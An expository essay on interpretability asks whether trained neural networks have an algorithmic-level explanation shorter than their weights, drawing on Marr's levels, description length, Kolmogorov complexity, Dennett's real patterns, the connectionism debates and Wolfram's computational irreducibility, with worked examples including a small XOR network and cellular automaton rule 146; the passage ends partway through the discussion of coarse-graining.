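# Whether neural networks have an algorithmic-level explanation above their matrix operations

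## What the question asks

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the network's layout and the arithmetic it performs on an input. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the ones the engineers want. Language models, image classifiers and many chess engines are made this way. Nobody writes down the method for getting from input to output, but the trained network still produces outputs, often very good ones. Researchers disagree about whether the network has a method that someone could state, or whether the arithmetic is already the simplest true account of how it works.

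### A network small enough to run by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two units in the middle, which practitioners call hidden units, and one output, y. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant of its own (its bias), and replaces the result by zero if it is negative. The output unit multiplies the two hidden values by further weights and adds them up. Let all four weights into the hidden units be 1, their biases 0 and −1, the weights into the output 1 and −2, and the output's bias 0. Then:

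h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

On the input (1, 1) the first hidden unit computes 1 + 1 = 2, the second computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The numbers 2 and 1 are the activations of the hidden units on this input, and the whole run from input to output is a forward pass. Four such runs give:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
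| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The step that turns negative numbers into zero is the nonlinearity, and the network could not produce this table without it. Layers that only multiply by weights and add reduce to a single formula, ax₁ + bx₂ + c, which cannot produce the last column. The first row requires c to be 0 and the middle rows require a and b to be 1, so the formula gives 2 for the last row instead of the value in the table.

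The network's substrate description consists of nine numbers, the wiring and the rule for combining them. It includes every part of the network without grouping any of them together. For larger networks, engineers write the same kind of description with matrices. A hidden layer is then h = max(0, Wx + b), where W is a table of weights and b is a list of biases. A language model has billions of weights and combines many such steps with a few other operations, but its substrate description is complete in the same sense, since anyone who has it can compute every output.

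### What, how, and in what material

The vocabulary for asking whether a neural network has an explanation above its matrix operations comes from David Marr, who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the solution of an information-processing problem into a theory of what the system computes and why, and a particular algorithm, which specifies how. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Its definition does not specify how to calculate it. The Fast Fourier Transform calculates it serially, and the methods of coherent optics calculate it in parallel, with light. The choice depends on the equipment. According to *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will pick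 the Fast Fourier Transform, and someone with a laser and photographic plates will pick the optical methods.

Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels of analysis, with a layer of mechanisms between algorithm and hardware. The three that became standard come from Marr's 1982 book *Vision*: the computational level (what the system computes and why), the algorithmic level (with what representations and by what steps) and the implementation level (in what physical form). Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, recall Marr's example of an adding machine. The computational level covers the fact that the machine adds, and the algorithmic level covers whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals.

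*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places a neural network's matrix multiplications at the implementation level, along with the chips that carry them out, and notes that people know essentially everything about that level. An algorithmic-level explanation would sit above it and describe how the network gets from input to output in terms of representations and steps, without mentioning individual weights.

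Some neuroscientists doubt that the scheme suits such systems. Pillow (2024), in *Marr’s three levels of analysis are not useful*, grants that one can discuss a sorting algorithm without discussing the computer that runs it. But he points out that a neural network's architecture and learning rule are often fundamental to what it can compute, so the levels are harder to separate. Recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, could plausibly belong at any of the three levels, and rival schemes have anywhere from two levels to seven. This seems a fair complaint about sorting research into three levels, but it matters little here, because the question requires only that some true description lie between a network's purpose and its weights. Pillow also quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon on those for whom "the connection is the computation", a view that implies a negative answer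 to the question.

### What the middle level adds

The table above shows that, at least on these four inputs, the network computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Two accounts of how it does so fit the table equally well. The network might output the size of the difference between the inputs, or it might add them and output how close the sum is to 1.

The input (½, ½) distinguishes the two accounts. The difference is 0 and the sum is 1, so the first account predicts an output of 0 and the second an output of 1. The network gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 1. The second account is right because both hidden units depend on the inputs only through their sum. We can use it to predict the output on untested inputs, such as (0.3, 0.7), and the effect of changing the network. The second hidden unit computes how far the sum exceeds 1, so if we hold it at zero, the network will output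 the sum, which is wrong only for (1, 1) among the inputs in the table. The account fails for negative sums, where the output stays at 0 however far the sum is from 1.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people who ask for an explanation of a network want its behaviour on unseen inputs explained. For example, someone who must beat a chess engine gains little from knowing that it is designed to win or from reading its machine code. If she learns that it searches exactly three moves ahead, she can prepare a threat that takes four moves to carry out.

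An algorithmic account also carries over from one system to another. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that without patterns of organisation that recur across different materials, investigators would have to write equations for all the parts of each mechanism, simulate the whole, and appeal to the simulation as the only explanation of what it did. Their example is two components that inhibit each other. Over a wide range of settings, this arrangement can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input falls much lower. Investigators can establish this without knowing what the components are. Similarly, in the small network, doubling the weights into the first hidden unit and halving the weight out of it changes three of the nine numbers but leaves every output the same, so the description "add the inputs and see how near the sum is to 1" still applies.

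### The trivial answer

One easy way to answer yes to the whole question is to count the forward pass itself as an algorithm, since it is a finite sequence of definite steps. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that without some interpretation of a trained network's internals, Marr's scheme yields only the lists of activations as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a similar notion, which they call the straightforward explanation. For a network f and an input x, it is the trace of the computation, with every intermediate number in order, and it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. For example, the calculation for (1, 1) above proves that y is 0.

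A network's output on any input can be explained by a trace of the calculation that produced it. If such a trace were enough, there would be nothing to dispute. But each trace is as long as the calculation it records and covers only one input, so the trace for (1, 1) doesn't indicate what the network will do on (½, ½). Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore accept that this explanation is always available but deny that it is usually a good one.

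An equally easy answer is to state what the network computes. "It computes exclusive or" and "it predicts the next word" are both short and true, but neither explains how. The dispute is over whether there is a description between these two levels that truly explains how the network works and is shorter than a description of its matrix operations.

"True" has to mean more than getting the outputs right, because the difference account got all four outputs in the table right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. They also require explanatory faithfulness, which means that the stages of the explanation must match the stages inside the network. The difference account fails this second requirement because two inputs with the same sum produce identical activations in the hidden layer, whatever the difference between them. Causal abstraction, a theory of when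 one causal model is a simplified version of another, formalises this kind of check.

### Four ways of answering no

People who doubt that networks have algorithmic-level explanations may mean any of four things:

1. No explanation above the substrate description exists.
2. One exists, but it is not compact: stating it takes about as much as stating the weights.
3. One exists, but people cannot understand it.
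4. One exists, but nobody can find it in practice.

The claim that neural networks have no algorithmic-level explanation can't be assessed until its scope is clear. It is false if it covers all networks, because the network with nine numbers has one. The serious version is about large trained networks. It could mean that nothing such a network does has an algorithmic-level explanation, or only that some of what it does lacks one.

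An explanation can be true without being compact. Suppose a network has memorised a million names, each paired with a random telephone number. "It looks the name up in a table" may well describe the steps correctly, but the explanation is incomplete without the table, which would take about as much space to write down as the weights. Marr allowed for a related possibility, which he called a Type 2 theory, where a problem may be solvable only by many processes at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description".

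A short explanation could still be useless if no one can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien" if they contribute to a network's computation but cannot be translated into human terms. They conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant, and think interpretability research is hopeless otherwise, but they offer no argument for the conjecture.

The last claim is about researchers and their methods as much as about networks. Researchers may be looking at the wrong variables, or the search may require too many resources. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention another risk, that findings about small components will never combine into a higher-level account, though they think it surmountable. Marr warned against concluding that a problem has no clean theory because nobody has found one, since we can never be quite sure that none exists.

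### The dispute of 2026

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, deny that neural networks are any great mystery. They criticize "mysterianism", a term from the philosophy of mind for the view that people cannot understand the human mind, and write that applying this view to machines people have built is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". Yarkoni, in *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, had already called the "mysterian" view of learned representations surprising and troubling, and the philosopher Chirimuuta had remarked that networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about what is inside.

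Guest and colleagues argue that people know a network's structure, because they designed it, as well as its purpose and the mathematical function it is trained to approximate. People often cannot predict what a network will do, but Guest and colleagues reply that the same is true of pendulums and databases, whose computational properties experts understand perfectly well. They also argue that because a single unit does much the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that nobody finds mysterious, a few thousand units should not be mysterious either. In their view, the part people do not understand is the data that the weights store in compressed form. They suspect that talk of not understanding the machine itself helps to sell it.

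Being unable to predict a system's behavior is poor evidence that an explanation is missing, since a chaotic system can still be well understood.

Critics replied in June 2026 that the preprint covers Marr's top and bottom levels but skips the middle one. Designers choose the arithmetic and supply the examples, but they do not choose the method the network learns. Knowing that a network was trained on chess games does not tell us whether it memorises positions or calculates ahead, or how far ahead it calculates. Knowing how a single unit works does not tell us the method either, because enough units together can approximate any continuous function, and a network that runs in a loop with enough memory can carry out any algorithm that a computer can. The small network above is a counterexample to the argument from parts to whole. A single logistic unit draws one straight boundary between its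 two answers, and no straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). A person could know everything about one unit and still have to discover that the network works by adding. Marr made the same point about physics when he noted that nobody describes thermodynamic effects with a separate wave equation for each particle. The appeal to compressed data also leaves the algorithm open, because data can be compressed in many ways and the way a network does it is its algorithm.

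Much of this dispute is over the word "understand", which, as Guest and colleagues themselves say, is not a technical term in these claims. If understanding a network means knowing its structure and purpose, then people understand every network they build. But they knew both before training, when the network could not yet do its task, so this knowledge cannot explain its later success. Understanding could also mean being able to state the steps by which a network works. That kind comes in degrees, and people have little of it for large networks. The critics have the stronger argument about what remains unknown.

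Researchers have not shown that trained neural networks have an algorithmic-level explanation to find. A network could in principle carry out any algorithm, but this does not imply that training produces one with a description shorter than the weights. "The middle level is missing" can mean either that researchers have yet to find such an explanation or that none exists above the arithmetic. Defining "understand" more carefully will not settle which is true.

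## What makes a description compact

People usually measure how compact an explanation of a network is by its description length, the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to state it in a fixed language. For example, a list of 5,000 weights at 16 bits each has a description length of 80,000 bits.

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is description length in a general-purpose programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the complexity K(x) of a bit string x as the length of the shortest program, together with any input it reads, that prints x and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, even though they look patternless, because a short program can calculate them. A string made by coin tosses almost always has a complexity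 close to its length, and the shortest program for it does little more than print a stored copy.

Changing the programming language changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. A Java program can run in Lisp with a translator, so a string's complexity in Lisp exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the translator's length. The translator is short compared with a very long string, but it may be longer than a small network. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a statement such as K(a) = b is not very meaningful.

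No program can compute K(x) for every x. A compression program such as gzip gives an upper limit, because if it shrinks a file, a shorter description exists. If it fails, the file may still have a pattern that gzip does not detect. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that limits what can be proved about complexity. For any formal system, there is a number L such that no proof within that system can show that a particular string has a complexity above L. L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models hold terabytes. So nobody can prove that a given language model's weights are close in length to their shortest description. Someone who denies that such models have compact explanations has to make a weaker claim or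 restrict which kinds of description count.

### The counting argument

Few functions have a description much shorter than a full table of their outputs. Take functions with 20 yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2²⁰ possible combinations, so each table takes 1,048,576 bits, and there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible tables. A description at least 20 bits shorter can have at most 1,048,556 bits, and there are fewer than 2 to the power 1,048,557 strings that short. Each string describes at most one table, so fewer than one table in 2¹⁹, or 524,288, has such a description. This holds in every language, because the count doesn't depend on what the strings mean.

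A network with 20 inputs and 5,000 weights of 16 bits can compute only functions that can be compressed, because its weights already describe the function in about a thirteenth of the length of its table. Most functions have no description that short. Whether the network's 80,000 bits can be shortened much further remains open. Most lists of 80,000 bits cannot be, by the same counting argument, but training does not pick weights at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the training examples come from a world with regularities, and that a network generalises to the extent that it picks these up; a network trained on randomised data may memorise, but it never learns to generalise.

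This is a good reason to expect some compression beyond the weights, though it doesn't show how much. Regularities can take a lot of space to state, and the neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording argue that this is true of much of what networks learn.

### A short recipe that explains little

Some networks certainly have a description far shorter than their weights: the training code, the data and the random seed. The seed is the number from which the computer generates all its apparently random choices. Running the code again with the same data and seed regenerates every weight exactly, as long as the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order each time.

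For AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, this recipe is very short. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of the game and the training algorithm are both simple to describe, while the resulting networks are large and play at a superhuman level. By Kolmogorov's measure, the weights contain hardly any information beyond that short program. They think this measure is clearly inadequate here.

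The recipe also doesn't explain how the network picks a move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional engine it played against, examined 70 million. With so much less search, AlphaZero presumably relied heavily on its network's evaluation of each position, and the recipe doesn't show what that evaluation is based on. Running the recipe would only produce the weights, which would still need explaining.

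*Complexity in the Universe*, by the physicist Charles Bennett, proposes a measure called logical depth. An object is logically deep if it contains internal evidence of having come from a long computation. A string of zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, because a program that quotes it runs quickly and no other program is much shorter. The second million digits of π may be deep, because no known program for them is both short and fast, though nobody has proved that none exists.

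Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. AlphaZero's network is plausibly deep in this sense. Copying out its weights is fast but takes a long program, and the only known short program plays all the training games again. Replacing real chance with a random seed makes no difference to the network's depth. Bennett remarks that if pseudorandom choices had replaced every accident in the earth's history, the earth's complex objects would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth.

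So the recipe leaves out the work of computing. An explanation should let people predict what the network will do without repeating the computation that made it. Finzi and colleagues build a similar condition into their measure, epiplexity, by counting only programs that finish within a set time. But speed is not enough by itself. A zip file unpacks quickly, yet as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, it is not obvious that it gives anyone more understanding than the original file.

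A language model's training recipe is longer than its weights, because the recipe includes the training data. A model with 10 billion 16-bit weights takes up 20 gigabytes. If it was trained on 10 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) at two bytes each, its training data takes up 20 terabytes, a thousand times as much. These figures are invented but realistic. Compressing the text would not make it smaller than the weights.

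A trained network can be described without listing all its weights. Finzi and colleagues use prequential coding, in which a sender encodes each token with the current network and then trains the network on that token. A receiver decodes each token and trains in the same way, and so builds an identical network. They then subtract the length of the data's code under the finished network from the total code length. The remainder estimates how much information has gone into the weights, and it can be much smaller than the weight list, especially for a large model trained on little data. The subtraction rests on a heuristic argument, but a stricter method, in which a student network learns from data that a teacher network generates, gives an explicit code for the student. So the weight list may well not be the shortest description of a language model. But the receiver has to repeat the training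 to decode the shorter description, which therefore explains no more than AlphaZero's recipe does.

### A rule and its exceptions

Proposed explanations of a network usually fit it imperfectly, and a two-part code puts a price on the misfit. It consists of a model followed by the corrections needed to recover the data exactly:

total length = length of the model + length of the corrections

The minimum description length principle, a standard method for choosing between statistical models, selects the model with the smallest total length, counting both the model's description and the corrections to its predictions. A more complicated model is better only if it shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the description.

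Suppose an investigator finds that the network with 20 inputs and 80,000 bits of weights mostly outputs yes when at least 11 inputs are on, and that this rule takes 400 bits to state. To recover the network's behaviour exactly, she must also list the input combinations on which the rule is wrong. Each exception takes 20 bits to specify, because there are 2²⁰ possible combinations.

| Exceptions | Rule is right on | Rule plus exceptions |
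|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of inputs | 400 bits |
| 1,049 | 99.9% | 21,380 bits |
| 3,980 | 99.62% | 80,000 bits |
| 10,486 | 99% | 210,120 bits |

At 3,980 exceptions, the rule and its exceptions are no longer more compact than the weights, even though the rule is still right on more than 99.6% of inputs. If the rule is right 99% of the time, it and its exceptions take up more than two and a half times as much space as the weights. Nearly all of that space goes to the exceptions, which are the residual, the part of the network's behaviour that the explanation does not account for.

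These totals depend on how she writes the list. She could number every possible set of exceptions of a given size and record only the right set's number, which moves the break-even point to about 9,700 exceptions. She might also find a pattern in the exceptions. If a second rule of 600 bits covered 9,000 of the 10,486 exceptions in the last row, the total would fall to 30,720 bits. A long list of exceptions counts against the rule that left them, but another rule may give a shorter total.

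### Patterns in noisy data

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used similar arithmetic to ask whether beliefs are real. He proposed that data contain a pattern if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, which lists every dot, whether or not anyone can devise that description. The description may use a rule that makes errors, as long as the rule and its corrections together are shorter than the bit map.

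Dennett's example is six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, with an amount of noise that varied between pictures. A bit map of one picture takes 900 bits. With 1% noise, about nine dots are wrong, and listing them takes 90 bits at ten bits each, so "ten black, ten white, with these exceptions" is much shorter than the bit map. With 50% noise, nothing remains of the bars. Although the same program printed that picture, Dennett thinks it is close to a contradiction to say it has a pattern that nobody could discern.

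With 25% noise the bars are still visible, but 225 dots are wrong. Dennett's method of listing them one at a time would take 2,250 bits, so the description fails his test. Numbering all the possible sets of 225 dots and giving the number of the right set takes only about 730 bits. That leaves some 170 bits for the rule, so the pattern passes. Ordinary compression also becomes gradually less effective as noise increases. In a figure by Tyler Millhouse on the website Geometry Matters, six 65-kilobyte images with increasing noise compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

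For networks, the test is too easy to pass if the full input-output table stands in for the bit map. The rule that is right on 99% of inputs is a real pattern in the network's behaviour, because describing the behaviour with it takes 210,120 bits, far fewer than the 1,048,576 bits of the full table. But that description is still longer than the weights, and a compact explanation above the matrix operations has to be shorter than the weights.

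Dennett also imagines two people who find different patterns in the same data. Jones has a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown has a complicated one and allows for few. Both can get rich by betting on the next dot, and Dennett sees no ground for calling only one of them right. He argues that two imperfect patterns could both predict well over the long run, disagree on important cases and be equally real, with no deeper fact to settle which is correct. Likewise, he holds that two people might agree exactly on what a device will do and still take it for different computers, because they disagree about which of its outputs are errors.

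If two rules compress a network's outputs equally well, though, an investigator can check them against the network's internal activity. The sum and difference accounts of exclusive or were tied on the four inputs in the table, but the hidden units depended only on the sum. Accounts might also tie on internal activity. If two equally compact accounts each fit most of it but erred in different places, the network would have no single correct algorithm, but both accounts would still explain it at a level above the arithmetic.

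### Description length as a standard for explanations

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use the two-part code to define a good explanation. The data are the network's workings, and the model is an explanation in terms that people understand. The length of the explanation is its complexity. The shorter the corrections, the more faithful the explanation. Statisticians who fit noisy data have to trade complexity against faithfulness, but researchers interpreting a network can study the network itself, free of noise. Gauderis and colleagues therefore fix a tolerance for error and look for the least complex explanation within it.

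The tolerance applies to each component the explanation covers as well as to the final output. "A mathematical function" is a true and very short description of any component, but nobody could rebuild the component from it, so it doesn't meet the tolerance.

Complexity is harder to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues put an upper limit on it by adding the bits needed to describe the network's parts and wiring to the bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts. Rearranging the network into simpler parts shortens the explanation by this measure only if it saves more bits on the parts and wiring than it adds to their interpretation.

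Gauderis and colleagues work through a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They assign 8 bits to each weight and 16 to each box or wire in a diagram of the network. The classifier takes 2,096 bits as a single matrix. Splitting it into an animal part and a colour part that share an intermediate stage reduces this to 1,824, and removing the colour part's link to that stage reduces it to 1,744. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact bit assignments matter less than the direction of the change, but the direction also depends on the assignments. At 75 bits for each box or wire, the three versions would take 2,273, 2,414 and 2,275 bits, and the single matrix would be the shortest.

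How compact a description is depends on the language, at least for small systems. Dennett considers an extreme case in which every picture has a proper name. A name like "F" looks short, but every possible picture of 900 dots needs its own name, and the longest names take as many bits as the bit map. Similarly, a language with one word for an entire network saves nothing, because someone has to define the word.

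A measure of compactness also has to specify what is being described. Braun and colleagues (2025) measure descriptions of a network's weights, and Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) measure descriptions of its activations. Weights include detail that has no effect on the outputs, as in the nine-number network. A short code for the activations may record which states occur without the steps that lead from one to the next. An algorithm consists of those steps, so a test for algorithmic-level explanation should measure descriptions of the computation. Researchers have attempted this on real networks by measuring the length of proofs about them, and by "surprise accounting", which adds up the surprise that remains once one has the explanation.

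Finally, someone has to decide how much error to allow, and on which inputs. Gauderis and colleagues let the user measure error on naturally occurring data only, or on internal states that an investigator has altered to test cause and effect. In the invented example, the 400-bit rule is right on 99% of inputs, which is enough for someone who can accept that error rate, but a person who needs every answer right will prefer the 80,000 bits of weights. These two people could disagree about whether the network has a compact explanation even if they agreed on every fact about it.

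## Systems that may be their own simplest description

For some systems, the simplest explanation of how they work may be a full description of their parts and how they all interact. Marr raised this possibility in 1977 when he described Type 2 theories. If a large trained network is such a system, its matrix operations are the simplest explanation of how it works.

### Marr's two types of theory

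Marr called a theory Type 1 when the problem it addresses splits cleanly into what to compute and how to compute it, as with the Fourier transform. Like a result in mathematics, such a theory only has to be found once. A problem with a Type 2 theory doesn't split this way, and its only theory is a description of the many processes that solve it together.

Marr's main candidate was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape as the fluid around it jostles it. At any moment only a few of the possible interactions along the chain matter, but those few are decisive, and which ones matter keeps changing. A simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, and Marr argued that it will prove inadequate if most of them are crucial at some stage of the folding. He thought the most promising studies of his time used brute force. Michael Levitt and Arieh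 Warshel, for example, modelled the chain and the forces on it and ran the simulation until the chain settled. Even their model simplified the protein by treating groups of atoms as single units, yet in some runs a small protein still folded into roughly the right shape.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by DeepMind, predicted the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. It does not simulate the forces on the chain from moment to moment, so predicting the final shape does not require following every interaction. But this doesn't give protein folding a Type 1 theory. AlphaFold may be just another Type 2 solution, since it has tens of millions of weights, draws on comparisons with related proteins, and doesn't show how the chain reaches its final shape.

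Marr suspected that English syntax was also of Type 2. A speaker has to turn something that is not a sequence into a string of words, and the listener has to turn it back. The rules of grammar might be little more than wired-in conventions for doing this. If so, an abstract theory of syntax would only approximate what happens. Marr compared such a theory to Béla Julesz's account of how people tell visual textures apart. Julesz proposed that two textures look different only if they differ in simple statistics of brightness, taken over single points or pairs of points. The theory was simple and its predictions were often correct, but Julesz found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same. Marr's rival account used many separate processes for grouping marks in an image, some with seemingly arbitrary preferences for vertical or horizontal arrangements. He warned that the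 true explanation may be very different in kind from a theory that predicts well.

Marr gives his account of texture as an example of a Type 2 theory, and it describes grouping processes, which are far above the level of neurons. So a problem can lack a Type 1 theory and still have an algorithmic-level explanation, though a long and untidy one. Concluding that a network has no explanation above its arithmetic would require the stronger claim that the interacting processes are the individual weights.

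Marr added in a footnote that the types lie on a spectrum. Physicists can usually treat influences separately, as with electrical and gravitational forces under normal conditions, but some processes involve several influences of roughly equal importance, and there are degrees in between. He also thought that finding a Type 1 theory shows that a problem has one, while a large, clumsy program that solves the problem is much weaker evidence that it has none. The programmers may have missed a simple theory among the many small decisions that any program requires. By this standard, a large network's success on a task is no evidence that the task lacks a clean theory.

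### The argument applied to networks

Carried over from proteins to networks, Marr's reasoning becomes:

1. Most of the interactions inside a trained network matter on some input.
2. A theory simpler than the network has to drop some of these interactions.
3. So any simpler theory is inadequate.

The first premise is an empirical claim that may be true of some networks and false of others. It is true of the network with nine numbers that computes exclusive or, because setting any one of its seven nonzero numbers to zero changes at least one of its four outputs. Yet the simpler account, on which the network adds the inputs and outputs how close the sum is to 1, gives exactly the right output whenever the sum is not negative. This account doesn't mention individual weights, but it combines their effects into one variable. The second premise treats summarising many interactions as if it were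 leaving some out.

The example is convenient because the four weights into the hidden units are all exactly 1. Had training produced 1.00, 1.03, 0.98 and 1.01, the two hidden units would compute slightly different sums, and the account would leave out that difference and be slightly wrong on most inputs. But a theory with small errors is inadequate only if the errors matter. They might matter in a folding protein, where a small push at the wrong moment can send the chain toward another shape. In a network, an error at one layer can grow or shrink in later layers, and the argument does not show which will happen.

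### Exact laws below, approximate rules above

A more careful version of the doubt is that higher-level rules exist but are not exact. Researchers debated it in the 1980s as part of a dispute over connectionism, the use of neural networks as models of the mind. The traditional approach modelled thought as a program that manipulates symbols, with roughly one symbol for each concept. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that the principles of cognition hold at a lower level he called subconceptual. At this level, the activity of many units replaces a single symbol, and many small numerical operations replace a single step such as fetching an item from memory.

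In such a network, each connection acts as a soft constraint, which other constraints can outweigh. When the network settles on a state that satisfies most of its constraints, it can appear to follow a hard rule. Smolensky expected it to deviate from the rule, because no part of the network applies it.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. "It counts the letters" is therefore a poor description of what GPT-4 did. The errors have a pattern, though, so adding a rule about common numbers would shorten the list of exceptions to the counting rule.

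Smolensky placed his subconceptual level between symbols and neurons, and he wrote that it is often important to analyse networks at a higher level, by combining the activities of many units into symbols. He did not think that weights are the simplest account of a network, but he denied that rules about concepts are complete. McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, singled out this conjecture, that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient, as especially worth exploring where intuition plays a large part. If the conjecture is true, predicting a network's behaviour exactly will sometimes require looking below the concepts. How often this is necessary, and how much it matters, depends on the size of the residual that rules about concepts leave.

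Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that builds thoughts out of reusable symbols has this property automatically, whereas a network might handle one sentence and not the other. They accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but then the symbol system would be the theory of the mind and the network only its implementation. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma that connectionism either fails to explain systematic thought or explains it by implementing the architecture it was meant to replace. Fodor and Pylyshyn also noted that the world has causal structure at many levels, so finding a network at one level doesn't settle what is true at the next.

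The dispute resumed in 2010 in a pair of articles in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. James McClelland and colleagues argued that structures such as rules and grammars are abstractions that are occasionally useful but often misleading, and that have no real basis in the processes that produce thought. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues preferred to start from the problem the mind has to solve, work out the ideal solution, and then ask how mental processes approximate it. They thought this gave researchers more freedom to test different representations.

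Fifteen years later, Griffiths had partly changed his view. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) accept that networks now do much of what once seemed to require symbols. About 67% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Networks trained on many small tasks can learn to combine new words systematically. A misspelling or a change of capitalisation can still alter what a language model does, but people are not perfectly systematic either. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. They suggest that symbolic systems describe the problem being solved, at Marr's computational level, while networks describe how minds approximate the solution.

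This division of labour may be sensible for psychology, but it doesn't answer the question about networks. It puts the network's own processes at the algorithmic level, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi would put an account that the matrix operations implement. Moving a description to another level doesn't make it shorter. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks implement symbol systems, work quite differently, or do something in between, and think researchers will have to look inside them to find out. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from behaviour is now much weaker, but they are still right that a system made of soft constraints could have exact rules at a higher level.

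### Processes with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, gave a different reason to doubt that complex systems have simpler descriptions. He called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome much faster than by running it. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps requires running all million steps or doing a similarly large computation.

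Wolfram studied irreducibility in elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells that all update at once, in steps. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some soon settle into a fixed or repeating pattern. Others produce patterns that look random, or small structures that travel and collide. He conjectured from numerical experiments that most of these complex rules are irreducible. Proofs are rare, but rule 110 is known to be irreducible because it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

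Irreducibility concerns the time a prediction takes, which is separate from the length of a description. Rule 110 can be written in eight bits. A large network takes billions of numbers to write down, but its forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers. A language model repeats the forward pass for every token it writes, and there may well be no way to predict its thousandth token without generating the first 999. Even then, the method it uses for each token could still have a short description.

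Irreducibility would still matter if it ruled out simple laws at a higher level. Wolfram suggested that it explains why people seem unable to model complex systems. If so, physicists might have to give up on solvable theories and only run simulations.

### Simple rules above complex detail

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this by trying to coarse-grain all 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of equal length and replaced each block with a single new cell, using a fixed table that gave each block pattern a colour. Then they looked for a new rule for these larger cells. Running the original automaton and then coarse-graining always had to give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule.

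Rule 146 is among the complex ones. A cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black, and otherwise turns white. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three and coloured the new cell black only if all three cells were black. In the table below, 1 stands for black, and all cells beyond the edges are white.

| Step | Rule 146 | Coarse-grained row |
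|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

Three steps of rule 146 correspond to one step of the coarse rule, rule 128. This is one of the simplest rules, and under it a cell is black only if it and both neighbours were black one step earlier.

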